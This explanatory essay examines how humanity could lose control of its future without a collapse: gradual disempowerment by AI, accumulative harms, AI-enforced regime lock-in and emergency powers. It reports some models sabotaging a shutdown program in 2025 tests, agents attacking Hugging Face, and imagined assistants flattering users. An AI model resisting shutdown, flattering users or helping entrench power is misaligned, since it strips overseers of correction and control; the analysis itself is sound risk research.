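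Archives of practical knowledge are much cheaper. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, has begun a collection called the Manual for Civilization. When Dartnell went through about 10 gigabytes of material on simple technologies for his book, he found 80% of it useless and about 5% extremely valuable. Selecting and testing the most valuable material would probably help survivors more than storing another copy of all of it.

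A recovery drill could test such instructions by having people try to rebuild a technology with only the tools and knowledge that survivors would have. The 80,000 Hours interview mentions a fund that wanted to pay for these drills. Dartnell points out that a realistic one would need thousands of people and take years, if not generations. A smaller drill could test a single step, such as whether a few dozen people with some scrap iron, a forest and a printed manual could make a working lathe.

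## Permanent loss of human control without a collapse

A society could permanently lose the power to choose its future while its farms, factories and laboratories kept working. An entrenched regime can arrest people who try to change it, and a capable enough AI system might prevent people from switching it off. By contrast, survivors of a collapse might lack coal, seeds or skills, but there would not necessarily be anyone stopping them from looking for more.

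Most lock-in is easier to undo, because it comes from the difficulty of getting everyone to change at once. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of railway gauges, the distance between the rails. The United States had more than twenty before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. Many Southern railways kept a wider gauge until 1886, when workers moved one rail inward by about three inches along some 11,500 miles of track in two days. The change took money and months of planning, but nobody used force to stop it.

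When people lose control of their society, they also lose the means of correcting other mistakes. Voters who regret a farming policy can elect a government that will end it, but if nobody can remove the rulers, the policy may last as long as those rulers stay in power.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have now from the chance that they will lose it permanently. People under military occupation may have almost no influence but be likely to regain it. If people hand more decisions to machines each year, they may be unlikely to keep their influence, even if they have plenty now. Regular elections do not prove that voters still decide anything important, because formal authority can outlast real influence.

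### How people could lose influence gradually

AI could reduce people's influence without anyone intending it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and a ruler needs soldiers and officials who are willing to obey.
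2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Competition pushes firms and governments to use the substitute, because those that refuse fall behind.
4. People lose the influence that came from being needed, and their votes and spending also count for less.
5. A loss in one area causes losses in others. Companies that need few workers can spend their profits on lobbying, for example, and a state that lives on those companies' taxes has a reason to listen.
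6. Eventually people no longer have enough influence to reverse the process.

The first step is plausible but hard to test. The closest existing case is a state funded by oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that governments did not generally become more autocratic as their resource income grew. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore keep a government serving people whose taxes it no longer needs. Oil is a limited comparison, though, because even an oil state needs people as soldiers, police and officials.

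The second step has hardly begun. The job losses that researchers can plausibly link to AI mostly affect young workers in a few occupations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will compete with people who use AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Those people might win because they are faster, even if they let the assistant's judgment replace their own. Important work could then drift away from human values while people still appeared to be doing it. The study does not treat all reliance on AI as harmful, since people can sensibly defer to good advice.

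### Whether owners and voters would keep control

People could lose their wages without losing their wealth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, points out that if machines earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to citizens. People would also still be the customers for AI-produced films, news and other culture, so it would have to appeal to them.

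Ownership mainly protects people who own something, and the richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine tenths of household-owned shares. The notes allow for the possibility that power could become extremely concentrated. They include a guess that, if AI reliably does what its owners want, a future in which every human loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by unreliable AI. For most people, however, rule by a few hundred owners and officials would also be a loss of control. They could still vote for higher taxes on capital, but only if the officials who command the police and army continued to accept election results.

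Even the owners' share of wealth could slowly shrink. Suppose people control 99% of the world's wealth and AI systems that nobody effectively supervises control the other 1%. If the wealth people control grows by 5% a year and the wealth the AI systems control grows by 10%, the AI systems will control half of all wealth after about 99 years.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how humans might permanently lose control without a collapse while about twenty leading AI companies compete. Customers choose assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks, while more careful people use less AI and fall behind. These AI systems are reliable enough not to seize power but never quite pursue their owners' interests. The author doubts that this middle state would last, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on the problem for years.

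A gradual process also gives people time to resist. Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual catastrophe include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it. He expects organized opposition like that of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and thinks today's skilled workers may be better placed to organize. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios may use AI.

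Both cases also show that workers' bargaining power depends on being needed. The studios still needed scripts, so the writers could withhold them. The Luddites had less bargaining power, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. A future government might not need willing soldiers to put down resistance. Slow change therefore helps people most if they act while employers and governments still depend on them.

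Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently across political systems. The European Union's labour protections might soften job losses, for example, while China's government can control both the technology and what people hear about it. These differences make a single worldwide outcome less likely, although competition could still push countries towards similar choices.

People can let AI make decisions without losing control, just as a patient who follows a good doctor's advice keeps control as long as she can change doctors. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to reliable AI could be a grave mistake, because human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. AI may make better decisions than those leaders, but people would still need a way to find out if it was unreliable and to take back control.

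### When small harms add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe comes from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by an AI system far more intelligent than people. An accumulative catastrophe begins with smaller harms that weaken society until a modest shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. Unlike gradual disempowerment, an accumulative catastrophe ends in collapse, but people lose much of their ability to correct mistakes before then.

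Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

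In the threshold model described earlier, each harm would raise A, the level below which a society's capacity keeps shrinking. If full capacity is 1 and A is 0.3, the society recovers from any loss smaller than 70%. Ten harms that each raise A by 0.05 bring it to 0.8, so a loss of just over 20% starts a permanent decline. But if one such harm occurs each year and people also undo a fifth of the accumulated rise each year, A never exceeds 0.55. The danger depends on both how often small harms occur and how fast people repair them.

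Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since output soon recovered. Her scenario is a possible sequence of events, and she doesn't estimate how likely it is. It still supports her proposal that regulators in different sectors share data on smaller AI harms, much as financial regulators look for systemic risk. Such monitoring would be useful even if these harms never led to a collapse.

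### How AI could keep a regime in power

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI might remove many of the causes that have ended past regimes. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that AGI would let an institution pursue almost any fixed goal for millions of years.

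The institution would first have to preserve its goal. Later generations argue about how a written constitution applies to cases its drafters did not foresee. An AI system that had learned the founders' wishes in detail could answer new questions, and the institution could store copies of it in many places.

The institution would then need officials who kept following its goal. People have ambitions of their own, grow old and sometimes refuse orders. AI systems could do all the work the institution needed to survive, and the institution could regularly test them or reset them to an earlier state. If a difficult question came up, it could start a fresh copy of the original system, explain the situation and ask what to do.

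Finally, the institution would have to defeat its opponents. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume it begins with uncontested military and economic power. It could then build more loyal AI systems than anyone else and watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them from building powerful weapons or a competing institution.

These abilities would counter several causes of past instability. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Soldiers have often joined a revolt or refused to suppress one, whereas AI systems designed for loyalty might do neither.

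The death of leaders may matter less. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Replacing a dictator's human supporters would therefore probably do more to preserve the regime than keeping the dictator alive.

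The paper is about whether lock-in is possible, not whether it is likely. Its authors are most confident that lock-in is possible for a society that stays on Earth for millions of years, because such a society could give up economic growth and new ideas to remain stable. An earlier Cold Takes essay, *Weak point in "most important century"*, called its author's main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it, although the discussion linked to informal notes by Riedel. The later paper fills in much of the missing reasoning, but nobody can yet test that reasoning on a real institution.

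In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power and the settlement of space could each make early choices last. He disputes the common expectation that the effects of today's choices will fade over very long periods. In his summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he says such mechanisms are fairly likely to be developed within our lifetimes, but that he is "not very confident that such events will occur".

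### Errors, rivals and missing evidence

Copies can protect a regime's instructions against random errors. If each of five copies independently has a 1% chance of corrupting an instruction, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.001%, so a majority vote would almost always recover the original. But a vote would not correct a misunderstanding that all the copies share (a common-mode failure).

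AI systems might also change their goals as they learn. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could prevent this by comparing systems with different experiences or, in the extreme case, by banning the kinds of thinking that lead to such changes. They do not claim that these methods, though plausible, would rule out every cause of change. Even if the goals did change, people would not necessarily regain power, because a regime could abandon its founders' goals and still control the police.

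Rivalry between countries is a stronger objection to worldwide lock-in. A regime that bans new ideas may lose a war to a neighbour that allows them. No government has the uncontested power that the lock-in argument depends on, and several would try to stop another from gaining it. But rivalry also strengthens the third step of gradual disempowerment, because a general who fears a faster enemy has a reason to let AI make more decisions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that only a few states and companies lead in AI, that they deal with one another repeatedly, and that honest AI advisers could help them agree on limits. Such an agreement could end the race, but if AI systems enforced it and nobody could later amend it, it would itself be a form of lock-in.

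The two arguments also rest on different assumptions about how reliable AI will be. Lock-in by a human regime requires AI that faithfully pursues a fixed goal, while the disempowerment of everyone, including AI's owners, is most plausible if AI never quite does what they want. Making AI reliable would therefore reduce the risk that everyone is disempowered, but make it easier for a regime to lock in its rule.

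No AI system has shown that it can hold power against determined opposition. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, some OpenAI models sabotaged a program meant to shut them down, even when instructed to allow it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 lost their access within days, and they depended on people for electricity and computers. To keep power permanently, AI systems would have to defend and maintain a whole industrial economy. Today's failures to do so are reassuring about the near future but are much weaker evidence about far more capable systems.

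A government that uses AI to stay in power would need less capable machines, because it already has laws, an army and power stations. It would mainly need a way to escape the limits on its authority, and a crisis could provide one.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Governments have good reasons to suspend normal procedures in a crisis, since a long debate delays the response. The Roman Republic allowed officials to appoint a dictator for up to six months, and for centuries dictators gave up their power on time. Sulla then took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

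Modern emergency measures have also had very different endings.

| Measure | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's detention without trial under Regulation 18B | 1939–1945 | The government revoked it at the end of the war in Europe |
| India's Emergency | 1975–1977 | Prime Minister Indira Gandhi called an election and lost |
| Egypt's emergency law | 1981–2012 | It expired the year after an uprising removed President Hosni Mubarak |
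| Syria's emergency law | 1963–2011 | The government lifted it during mass protests |
| Germany's Reichstag Fire Decree | 1933–1945 | Foreign armies defeated the Nazi regime |

These cases are too few to show how often emergency powers last, but they suggest what ends them. Britain kept a working parliament during the war, and Gandhi gave up power after Indian voters rejected her. In Egypt the army announced that it would not use force against the protesters. In Germany no group inside the country managed to remove the regime, which fell only when foreign armies defeated it. AI police or soldiers could make a refusal like the Egyptian army's impossible, and a world government would face no foreign armies.

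Repealing a law isn't enough to restore public control if the same people keep their power. Syria's government kept shooting protesters after it lifted the emergency law, and President Bashar al-Assad ruled until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. A measure can also last for generations and still be reversible. Britain introduced income tax in 1799 to pay for a war with France, abolished it after the war and brought it back in 1842, supposedly for three years. The tax still exists, but Parliament has to renew it every year and could let it lapse.

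Temporary control is most dangerous when rulers can use it to gain more control. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one. Suppose a regime has a 20% chance of falling in each decade. Its chance of lasting a century is about 11%, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If it instead uses each decade to halve its risk of falling in the next, it has about a 65% chance of never falling.

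Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime stable enough to last a few decades could use that time to improve its methods of staying in power, so its leaders would not need a plan for permanent rule when they first declared an emergency. But they would need to keep reducing the risk of losing power for as long as they ruled. Wars, economic failure and quarrels among the leaders could raise that risk again.

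### Handing decisions to AI in a crisis

A society could also lose control by delegating too much in a hurry. Suppose a cyberattack spreads through a power grid faster than its operators can respond, so the government gives an AI system authority to disconnect lines and ration electricity. The system does well, and the government keeps it after the attack. The company that runs the grid stops training new operators, the experienced ones retire, and ten years later nobody is confident enough to turn the system off.

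*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) describes a similar sequence for governments that have AGI. Public outrage focuses on a few issues, which makes human debate look inefficient and gives officials a reason to delegate more to AGI. People then lose the skills to challenge AGI's decisions, even though they still vote and hold office. The paper treats this final stage as irreversible, but its argument is theoretical and does not measure how quickly these skills would disappear. The studies of doctors and pilots do not show that a whole government could not relearn them, especially if other countries still had people who could teach them.

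Governments have begun experimenting with official roles for AI. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. The title was partly symbolic, and the government could withdraw it. Withdrawing a system that ran hospitals or the electricity supply would be much harder if no staff were ready to take over.

A law could make an AI system's emergency authority expire after, say, 90 days unless parliament renewed it. An expiry date alone would give little protection, because parliament would have to keep renewing the authority if nobody else could do the work. So staff could also run the service without the system for one day every few months, and a separate team could keep the means to shut it down. These precautions would cost money and sometimes make the service worse.
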